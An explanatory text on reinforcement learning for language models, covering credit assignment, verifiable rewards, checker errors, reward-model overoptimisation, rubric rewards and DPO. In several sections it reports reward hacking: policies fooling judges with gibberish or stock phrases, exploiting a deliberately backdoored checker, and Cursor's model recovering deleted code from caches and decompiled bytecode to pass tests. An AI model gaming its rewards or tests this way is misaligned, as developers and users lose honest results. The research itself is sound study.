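PPO already had a component for credit assignment, the value network. With a pass-or-fail check, its prediction for a partial answer is the chance of success, and the credit for a step is the change in that prediction,

$$A(s_t)=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the text before the step and $s_{t+1}$ the text after it. If a step raises the chance of success from 30% to 90%, it earns 0.6, and the routine algebra that follows earns almost nothing. With accurate predictions, irrelevant text would receive hardly any push, and much of the noise from long answers would disappear.

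In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) checked whether the value network's predictions were accurate. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on MATH and had it complete each partial solution 256 times. The share of successful completions gave them a close estimate of the true value. At best, 65% of the network's predictions fell within 0.05 of this estimate, and the share was much lower at the start of training.

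In another test, they sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the network gave its highest value to the best one. For most of training, it did little better than chance. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data and later ones vary more.

The standard check on a value network had missed all of this. It measures how much of the variation in rewards the network's predictions explain, and the scores were good, at 0.7 to 0.9. A network could score that well by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it couldn't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

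Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the value network with more sampling. A program can restart a language model from any point in a text, which is rarely possible with a robot. Their method, VinePPO, samples nine continuations from each step and estimates that step's value as the share that succeed. In 70% to 90% of cases, these estimates were within 0.05 of the true value. VinePPO reached higher final accuracy than PPO and GRPO on MATH and GSM8K. Each update took up to twice as long as PPO's on the 7-billion-parameter model, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time.

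Better credit assignment therefore helps. The study also explains why GRPO lost so little by dropping the value network, which had barely distinguished good steps from bad ones. But the study's method takes a lot of compute for long answers. With nine continuations from each of 100 steps, a single 10,000-token attempt would need 900 continuations averaging about 5,000 tokens. A developer could use the same 4.5 million tokens to sample 450 more complete attempts.

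### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

DeepSeek tried step rewards while developing R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, since automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough. The policy can also learn to exploit the mistakes of a learned step judge, and retraining the judge takes more computation and complicates training. The team did find such judges good at ranking finished answers, as Lightman and colleagues had, but in large-scale training the benefit did not justify the extra computation. The team added that its failures don't prove the approach unworkable.

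Value networks have another difficulty with long reasoning. A model may make a mistake early on and correct it thousands of tokens later, so a partial answer reveals little about the final result. *DeepSeek-R1* also compares PPO and GRPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse with the usual settings, but nearly caught up when the team raised λ from 0.95 to 1. This parameter controls how much PPO relies on the value network's later predictions in place of the actual reward. At 1, the credit for each token is the final reward minus the network's prediction at that point. PPO improved when it relied less on the network to divide the credit among steps.

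DeepSeek's attempt at tree search, in which a program explores many branches of a solution, also failed, partly because the search needed a good value network. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) later used tree search in training without a value network. It checked the final answer at the end of each branch and passed the result back to the earlier steps. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks and needed 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than a longer run of ordinary training. It searched only on problems the model usually failed, because searching on every problem would have taken too much computation.

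R1-Zero learned from a verdict on each finished answer, even when answers could run to 65,536 tokens. It had no step rewards, value network or tree search. The argument about credit assignment had made this look hopeless, so that argument must have been incomplete.

### How averaging finds the useful steps

A single attempt gives most of its tokens the wrong credit, but the errors cancel over many attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time. In half of its attempts it checks its addition, and those attempts succeed 40% of the time, while the rest succeed 20% of the time. With a baseline of 0.3, a success has a weight of 0.7 and a failure has a weight of −0.3. The average weight of an attempt with a check is

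$$0.4\times0.7+0.6\times(-0.3)=0.10,$$

and without a check it is −0.10. Training therefore makes checking more common, although no part of the program ever identified the check as the useful step. A habit with no effect on success, such as writing "thus" instead of "so", has an average weight of zero.

The same holds for every token. In the plain policy gradient,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,g_t\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_t-V_t)\,g_t\big],$$

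where $V_t$ is the true chance of success before token $t$ and $Q_t$ is the chance after it. The left side uses only the final reward, and the right side uses perfect knowledge of each token's effect. Their averages are identical. Perfect credit assignment would reduce the noise, but it would not change the direction in which training moves on average.

The number of attempts this takes depends on how much a step changes the success rate. In the example, about 100 attempts with a check are enough for the average of 0.10 to differ from chance by two standard errors. If checking raised the success rate only from 29% to 31%, it would take about 10,000. R1-Zero's run had several million attempts. The attempts can be on different problems, since every sum provides evidence about whether checking helps.

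An answer's effective length is also shorter than its token count. When the model is almost certain of a token, that token's term $g_t$ is close to zero, so predictable text such as the second half of a word adds little noise. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps hardly changed the chance of success, which suggests that a few decisions determine most results.

Averaging over many samples removes the effect of luck, but not of bad reasoning that reliably reaches the right answer. The belief that every prime is odd usually leads to the wrong answer, 75, so more samples would count against it. But if a false shortcut gave the right answer nine times out of ten, more samples would reinforce it more consistently. Developers who need sound reasoning as well as right answers therefore still have a reason to check the steps.

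### Supervision through a straw

Andrej Karpathy gave the most quoted version of the remaining objection in October 2025. "Reinforcement learning is terrible," he told Patel, though he thought imitation, the earlier method, was much worse. The model may work for minutes on an attempt and then learn only whether the final answer was right, which Karpathy compared to "sucking supervision through a straw". Training also reinforces the wrong turns in a successful attempt, whereas a person would review which parts had gone well.

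Karpathy is right about a single update, but over many updates, failed attempts discourage a wrong turn that lowers the chance of success more than lucky ones reinforce it. His objection is therefore best understood as one about the amount of training needed, which rises steeply with the length of the task. By the rough noise formula above, when attempts are ten times as long, it takes ten times as many of them to get an equally clear signal, so the total number of tokens rises a hundredfold. This adds to the shortage of information, which Ord estimated for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at less than one bit per 10,000 tokens.

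Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* describes the optimistic case, in which algorithms learn about individual tokens from a single reward given after millions of tokens. The averaging argument shows that this is possible in principle, but not that a company could afford it.

When Patel asked why developers didn't reward each step, Karpathy answered that they were trying to, with language models as judges, but that the model being trained soon learns to fool them. In one run, the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score because the judge was giving full marks to solutions that began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh". He thought that training against such a judge might work for 10 or 20 training steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

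Karpathy expected the use of reinforcement learning in fine-tuning to keep growing substantially, but he looked to other ways of learning for real breakthroughs, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*. In a December review quoted by Willison (2025), he called training on verifiable rewards the new major stage of the year.

### Written feedback in the middle of a task

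Much of the work on this problem in 2026 uses information that ordinary training discards. A program that fails its tests, for example, often produces an error message with a line number, but GRPO reduces all of this to a zero. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, turn the message into credit for individual tokens. The model writes an answer $y$ and receives feedback $f$. The same model then reads its answer again with the feedback in the prompt, and each token earns

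$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

If the feedback makes a token less likely, the update lowers that token's probability. In one example, the model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback was "Don't include n." This feedback barely changed the probability of most tokens but lowered it around the mistake. The method takes little extra compute, because the model only has to reread an answer rather than write a new one.

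An 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.8% on programming problems from LiveCodeBench with this method, and 41.2% with an improved version of GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. Where the only feedback was pass or fail, Hübotter and colleagues showed the model one of its own successful attempts instead. The average across science and tool-use tasks was 70.2%, against 66.6% for GRPO, though GRPO did better on the biology questions.

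Token-level credit of this kind isn't always accurate. The token rewards for an answer sum to $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,f)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which measures how strongly the answer and the feedback are associated. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) points out that a model can raise this number with stock phrases that fit the feedback whatever the problem. To discourage this, the paper penalises answers that would remain likely for unrelated problems.

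Other methods differ in where the feedback comes from. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model revises its answer after a critique, then learns to write the better answer on the first attempt. *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a judge that can reason at length about an attempt before commenting. Two others use automatic checks to avoid the weaknesses of learned judges. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks each operation in a program against the types of data it may accept and return. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets step labels from Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and uses them to train a verifier for proofs in ordinary prose. That verifier is still a learned judge, but people don't have to label its training data.

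Cursor already trains a commercial model with written feedback on individual mistakes. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes programming attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, with hundreds of calls to tools such as file search. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, it gets an error message and carries on, and one bad call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as a reminder of the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the wrong tool and more likely to choose a valid one. For that turn only, training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint.

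Cursor used such hints for coding style and communication as well as tool errors, and it kept the reward for the whole attempt. The announcement does not compare training with and without the hints, so their contribution to Composer 2.5 is unknown. The method also requires someone or something to notice the mistake. A call to a missing tool produces an error message, but a poor design decision early in a long project usually does not.

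## Where would a trustworthy reward come from?

Averaging over many attempts can find the useful steps only if each attempt is scored correctly. The rules of Go determine who won, but text has no built-in score, so developers have to construct one to train on. Before 2024, these scores tended to stop reflecting the quality of the text once a model had trained against them for long enough.

### Training on an automatic metric

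The obvious candidates for a reward were the metrics that researchers already used to compare systems. For summaries, the usual metric is ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a model at Salesforce to summarise news articles. They first trained it to imitate human summaries, then used a policy gradient to raise its ROUGE score directly. Five people rated each of 100 summaries from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it.

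| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE as the reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE score wrote the least readable summaries. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button opened with two good sentences, then broke up into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." It still scored 50.00, while the imitation model's summary of the same article scored 41.58. Fragments can match words in the human summary, and ROUGE doesn't penalize unfinished sentences.

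Paulus and colleagues repaired the model by training on imitation and reward together. This lowered the ROUGE score by about a point but produced the best ratings from people. The imitation term acted much like a KL penalty, keeping the model close to ordinary human writing. Irpan retold the case in his 2018 essay as a warning that a reward function has to capture exactly what the developer wants.

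### How a reward model fails under pressure

A reward model can penalise a broken sentence that ROUGE would miss, but the language model can still learn to exploit the reward model's errors during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how soon this happens.

Tracking true quality throughout a run would be expensive, because people would have to rate thousands of answers at every stage. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, to compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against one of the small models, which served as the proxy, while the gold model scored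 its answers without influencing the training.

The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, the gold score in reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves early on, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the proxy misleads the policy as the policy moves away from its starting point. Setting the curve's slope to zero gives a peak at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The gain falls back to zero at $e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far from the start. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A run about 2.7 times as long as the best one would therefore end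 with a model no better than the one it began with.

Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to the proxy misjudging answers unlike those it had learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of every gain in the score is real, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

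They also tested ways to postpone the peak. Larger reward models and more comparisons helped. A KL penalty did not improve the best gold score. Quality depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty just stopped it sooner. They cautioned that this result might be sensitive to their settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than the smaller one, but it also had less to gain. They calculated that collecting new comparisons in several rounds would raise the final score, but each round would need more human judgement.

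This explains why a developer could not simply run RLHF for longer. Extra computation took the policy past the peak sooner, and moving the peak required better or more plentiful human data. Any method that searched hard for a high proxy score would have had the same problem, not just policy gradients. Gao and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when they did no training and instead picked the answer with the highest proxy score from a large sample.

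Later work suggests that human data is an expensive way out. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable gain in true quality, which is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\log M$ from 10.3 to 12.6, and the gain by only about a tenth. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Those experiments reweighted or selected answers from a fixed model and did not run reinforcement learning, though the theoretical limit applies to any policy that learns from the comparisons.

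### Karpathy's "vibe check"

Andrej Karpathy made the best-known case for this doubt in August 2024, when he compared RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which learned from winning and losing. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities* summarises his argument. If DeepMind had used RLHF, people would have picked the board position they preferred from each of perhaps 100,000 pairs. Those choices would have trained a reward model, and the program would have learned to reach positions that looked good to people. Karpathy expected this to work badly, since a position can look good and still lead to a loss.

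In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, he called the reward model "just a vibe check". He also repeated that RLHF can't run for long before the model learns to game its reward. He wrote that nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated "actual RL" on a language model in an open domain and at scale, because open-ended tasks have no equivalent of winning a game. He asked how anyone would give an objective reward for summarising an article, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python. He thought this was possible in principle but would take creative thinking.

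OpenAI announced o1 the following month. OpenAI trained it on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. Most of Karpathy's examples, such as judging a joke, still had no objective score. The Java example is an exception, because a program can run the old and new code on the same inputs and compare the results. Karpathy was right that open-ended rewards are hard to obtain, but o1 showed that a developer could achieve a lot without them.

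### Replacing the reward model with a program

This approach is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name that November in *Tülu 3*, a fully open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. They kept PPO and the KL penalty from RLHF but replaced the reward model with a function $v(x,y)$ that returns 10 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. They described the method as a simplified form of earlier ones, including Zelikman and colleagues' training on self-made examples.

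The function that checked answers depended on the kind of problem. For 7,473 word problems from GSM8K, it took the last number in the model's answer and compared it with the known result. For 7,500 competition problems from MATH, it looked for the final answer in several formats. Another 14,973 prompts combined an ordinary request with a constraint that a program can check, such as a minimum length, and each type of constraint had its own test.

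The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K, where it had little room to improve. The 405-billion-parameter model rose from 59.9% to 67.3% on MATH. Adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward made the results noisier, so the team used the verifiable reward alone. The team also found that policies that moved further from their starting point usually had a lower average across all its benchmarks, so a correct reward for one skill does not prevent losses in others.

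A language model can still train against such a reward for much longer than against a reward model. A program that looks for 77 at the end of an answer works as well at the end of training as at the start, however strange the reasoning has become, because it reads so little of the text that unfamiliar writing can hardly mislead it. DeepSeek used such checks for R1-Zero's long training run.

### What the checkers miss

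A checker is still software, and it can be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of such errors. Different checkers tend to fail in different ways.

| Checker | What it compares | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The final answer with a reference answer | Rejects right answers written in another form |
| Unit tests | A program's output with the expected output on chosen inputs | Accepts wrong programs that the inputs don't expose |
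| Proof checker | A formal proof with a formal statement | Accepts a proof of a statement that doesn't express the intended problem |

Rule-based checkers can reject a right answer because it is written differently from the reference, such as "1/2" instead of "0.5". In mathematics, according to Gupta and Joshi, they almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of right ones. On general science questions they reject 42% to 65%. *TinyV* (2025) traces most of these rejections to ordinary words in either the model's answer or the reference. Configuration also matters a great deal: four setups of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correctly rewritten answers. One setup also had a bug that made it accept answers off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more.

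Unit tests mostly err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs, because they check only a limited number of inputs. Suppose a model has to write a program that adds up the primes below any given number, and the tests check only 10 and 20. A program that returns 17 for 10 and 77 for everything else passes. Real test suites are more thorough, but not always thorough enough to catch wrong programs. An automated attacker found patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests on 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repairs. Language models can't easily solve this by writing better tests. In the same study, 61.9% of the tests they wrote to repair the test suites were defective and rejected the correct patch.

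Proof checkers are the most reliable of the three. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, but someone first has to translate the problem into Lean. If the translation includes a condition that nothing can satisfy, the statement is trivially true, and proving it doesn't solve the original problem. An audit of five benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including statements of this kind and others that were impossible to prove.

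A developer can reduce wrongful rejections by adding a second checker. *TinyV* uses a small language model to review only the answers that the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points with 6% more time per training step. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to compare by rule, and much less when they are plain numbers. But *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that model-based checkers, though more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers, are easier to fool once a policy trains against them.

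### Random mistakes and exploitable ones

The number of errors a checker makes is a poor guide to the damage. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that it accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. If the errors are random, the average reward for a right answer exceeds that for a wrong one by

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

A checker that rejects 40% of correct answers and accepts 40% of wrong ones has $J=0.2$. Its signal is a fifth as strong as a perfect checker's, but it still favors correct answers on average. Lv and colleagues, whose experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

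An error that the model can trigger at will is far more harmful. Egashira and colleagues deliberately altered a checker for arithmetic tasks so that it also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". A model trained with this checker solved 0.6% of the tasks, while one trained with the correct checker solved 85.6%. When the trigger was opening an answer with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because using it earned too little reward.

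Random errors in the reward cancel out over many attempts, but training reinforces a loophole that reliably earns reward just as it would reinforce a useful habit like checking a sum. How quickly a model learns to exploit the loophole depends on how often it initially triggers it by chance.

Language models used as checkers have many such loopholes. Some approve an answer that is only a colon. In one training run, the judge rewarded phrases that introduce a line of reasoning, and the policy ended up writing "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. In another experiment, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

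### Building tasks that are hard to cheat

As developers extended reinforcement learning from single answers to longer work, they had to supply training environments for models to work in. An environment consists of the actions a model can take and the things those actions affect, such as a copy of a software project or an imitation of a booking website. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. In 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at startups and AI developers about the business of supplying these environments for the research group Epoch AI.

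Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward without doing the intended task, as the most important quality of an environment. A model asked to fix a bug may search for the published solution or copy the fix from the project's later history. The first version of a grader rarely prevents this, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations". Models had become less prone to cheating over the previous year, but the problem remained the top priority.

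Cursor saw more inventive versions while training Composer 2.5. It created harder problems by having an agent remove a feature from a working codebase while keeping the rest functional. The model then had to rebuild the feature, and the project's tests provided the reward. In one case the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct an outside library's interface.

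The tests may have judged the resulting code correctly in both cases, but they could not show whether the model had designed the missing part or found it. The exercise was useful only if the model had designed it. Cursor noticed the problem with the help of monitoring agents that looked at how the model worked. A grader that sees only the final code would have missed it. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for its predecessor, so people could not have inspected every attempt.

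Good tasks are also expensive. Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 for most tasks and occasionally $20,000 for a complex piece of software engineering. A simple imitation of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a product such as Slack costs about $300,000. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Developers still spend much more on computation. The startup Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computation per task, so a developer who saves a few hundred dollars by buying a poor task may waste several times as much on computation.

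Interviewees said the main bottleneck was keeping quality high while producing more, and money does not remove it. Finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Tasks also have to suit the model's current ability. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds in about 70% of attempts. Training therefore requires a constant supply of new tasks as models improve.

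### Rubrics for answers without a key

For questions with no single right answer, many developers now use a rubric, a written list of criteria for a particular question. A language model judges each criterion separately. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this at Scale AI, which sells training data. A strong model read each question and a reference answer and wrote between 7 and 20 criteria. In the simplest version, the reward for an answer is

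$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_jc_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. Suppose a medical question has one of each, and an answer meets the essential and the optional criterion. Its reward is 1.3 divided by 2.0, or 0.65. A rubric with a single criterion, "the final answer is 77", is an ordinary verifiable reward.

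In a second version, which worked best, the judge reads the rubric and gives the whole answer one mark from 1 to 10. On 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, with criteria written by physicians, the 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 35.9%. It scored 23.9% when trained with a judge that had no rubric, and 31.7% when the judge could compare the answer with a reference answer. Rubrics written without a reference answer gave 32.0%, so much of the benefit came from the knowledge in the reference.

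The HealthBench scores may be inflated because, in the main comparison, the same model, GPT-4o-mini, was the judge in both training and the final evaluation. A policy that had learned the judge's weaknesses would have looked better than it was. The improvement on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is more reliable evidence because the questions have an answer key, but it was much smaller, a relative gain of at most 7% over the judge without a rubric.

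*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same company, shows how large the distortion can be. The team trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models from different companies then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the team counted how many of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three graders.

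With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Gao and colleagues had measured a similar rise and fall. The judge had often given full credit to an answer that met only half of a criterion, or assumed that an answer contained something it never stated.

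A better judge did not fix the rubrics. When the three graders used the rubric, they preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Listing everything a good answer should leave out is much harder than listing the facts it should include. The study used only model graders and one training run per setting, but the result is much like the one Paulus and colleagues got from ROUGE.

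*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes policies that earned credit even more easily, by asserting that their answers were correct. The average rubric score of these answers fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when a judge regraded them with instructions to ignore such claims. At one late point in training, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of the prompts, so GRPO had no differences in score to learn from on those prompts.

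Developers are trying to close these gaps in several ways. The judge in *OPD Before RL* has to quote the text that satisfies each criterion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that the policy doesn't train on one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. Rubrics can also supplement a verifiable reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that training on both closed problems, scored by automatic checks, and open questions, scored with rubrics, worked better than training on either alone. It also reports that rubrics can penalise bad reasoning behind a right answer.

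The least settled case is work judged largely by taste, such as Karpathy's joke. A judge that reasons before giving its verdict should be harder to fool. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies trained with such judges scored well with the stronger model used to evaluate them. They won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark, partly because they had learned to write in ways that also fooled that model.

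## Was training on human feedback a one-step problem?

Karpathy objected to the reward when he asked for "actual RL" on language models, but other researchers had noticed that the task itself was unusual. An agent that plays Go or an Atari game makes a move, sees how the situation has changed and moves again, often hundreds of times before the game ends. In RLHF, the model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score, and the episode ends. The next prompt does not depend on the answer.

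This makes RLHF close to a contextual bandit, a learning problem with one choice and one reward per situation and no later states to plan for. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine, where a gambler chooses an arm to pull and sees what it pays. The "context" is whatever the learner knows before choosing, which in RLHF is the prompt. If RLHF was only a bandit problem, researchers might learn little from its success about harder kinds of reinforcement learning.

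### One choice or a thousand

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the training setup as "a bandit environment" in which each episode starts with a random customer prompt and ends after the model responds and receives a reward. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) also describes RLHF as a contextual bandit.

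The same training also fits the standard formal description of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, and a rule for how each action changes the state.

| | Token by token | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text so far | The prompt |
| Action | The next token | The complete answer |
| Effect of the action | The token joins the text | The episode ends |
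| Reward, apart from the KL penalty | Zero until the last token | One score |

The problem is large even when it has only one step. *REBEL* (2024) treats each possible answer as one arm and notes that the number of arms grows exponentially with the length of the answer. Learning therefore depends on a model that already favours sensible answers and can apply what it learns from one answer to others.

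The two descriptions lead to the same update under two conditions: each token is simply appended to the text, and the reward comes last. In general, the probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of the model's actions and the probabilities of the states that follow. Appending a token always has the same result, so the second set of probabilities are all 1. If $R$ is the final reward, then

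$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The left side reinforces each of the $T$ tokens by the reward that follows it, and the right side reinforces the whole answer as a single action. The two sides are equal because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For the same reason, the KL penalties on the tokens add up to the penalty on the whole answer.

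The equation requires every token to receive the full reward. In games and robotics, developers usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor such as 0.99 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, the first token of a 1,000-token answer would receive only about 0.00004 of the final reward. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) that RLHF programs usually set the factor to 1, so all the tokens count as parts of one action.

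The descriptions differ when some part of the training treats tokens differently, such as a value network or a separate reward for each token. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) favours the token-level description because it allows token rewards, and because a policy over whole sentences doesn't reflect that the model writes one token at a time. That is a good reason to use it if reliable token rewards are available. If the only reward is a final score, the token-level description can make the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average direction.

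### The best policy under a KL penalty

Treating the answer as one action also makes it possible to calculate where RLHF is heading. For a prompt $x$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that earns the highest average reward after the KL penalty. As before, $\rho$ is the starting model and $\beta$ is the price of moving away from it. Writing the reward $r$ as $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$ combines the reward and the penalty into one logarithm, and the quantity to maximise becomes

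$$\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and it doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results.

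Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 |
| $e^{r/\beta}$ | 1 | 7.39 |
| Starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$ | 0.80 | 1.48 |
| Best probability | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The best policy still gives the worse answer about a third of the time, for a net score of 0.41. Always giving the better answer would earn a reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.80, for a net score of 0.20. Leaving the model unchanged would also score 0.20, because it already gives the better answer a fifth of the time. With a smaller penalty for departing from the original model, at $\beta=0.1$, the best policy gives the better answer with a probability above 0.999.

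Nobody can use the formula directly on a real model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. RLHF instead approaches the best policy gradually, by sampling answers and reinforcing the good ones.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid both the sum and the sampling. They rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the best policy:

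$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

They then used a common model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards, through the function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels in the subtraction. A developer can therefore train the language model directly on human choices, by minimising

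$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\rho(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\rho(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that people preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected.

In the example with two answers, the rewards differ by 1, so people would prefer the second answer about 73% of the time. Given enough of these choices, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are 0.35 and 0.65, the same as in the table. The model reaches this policy without anyone calculating a reward.

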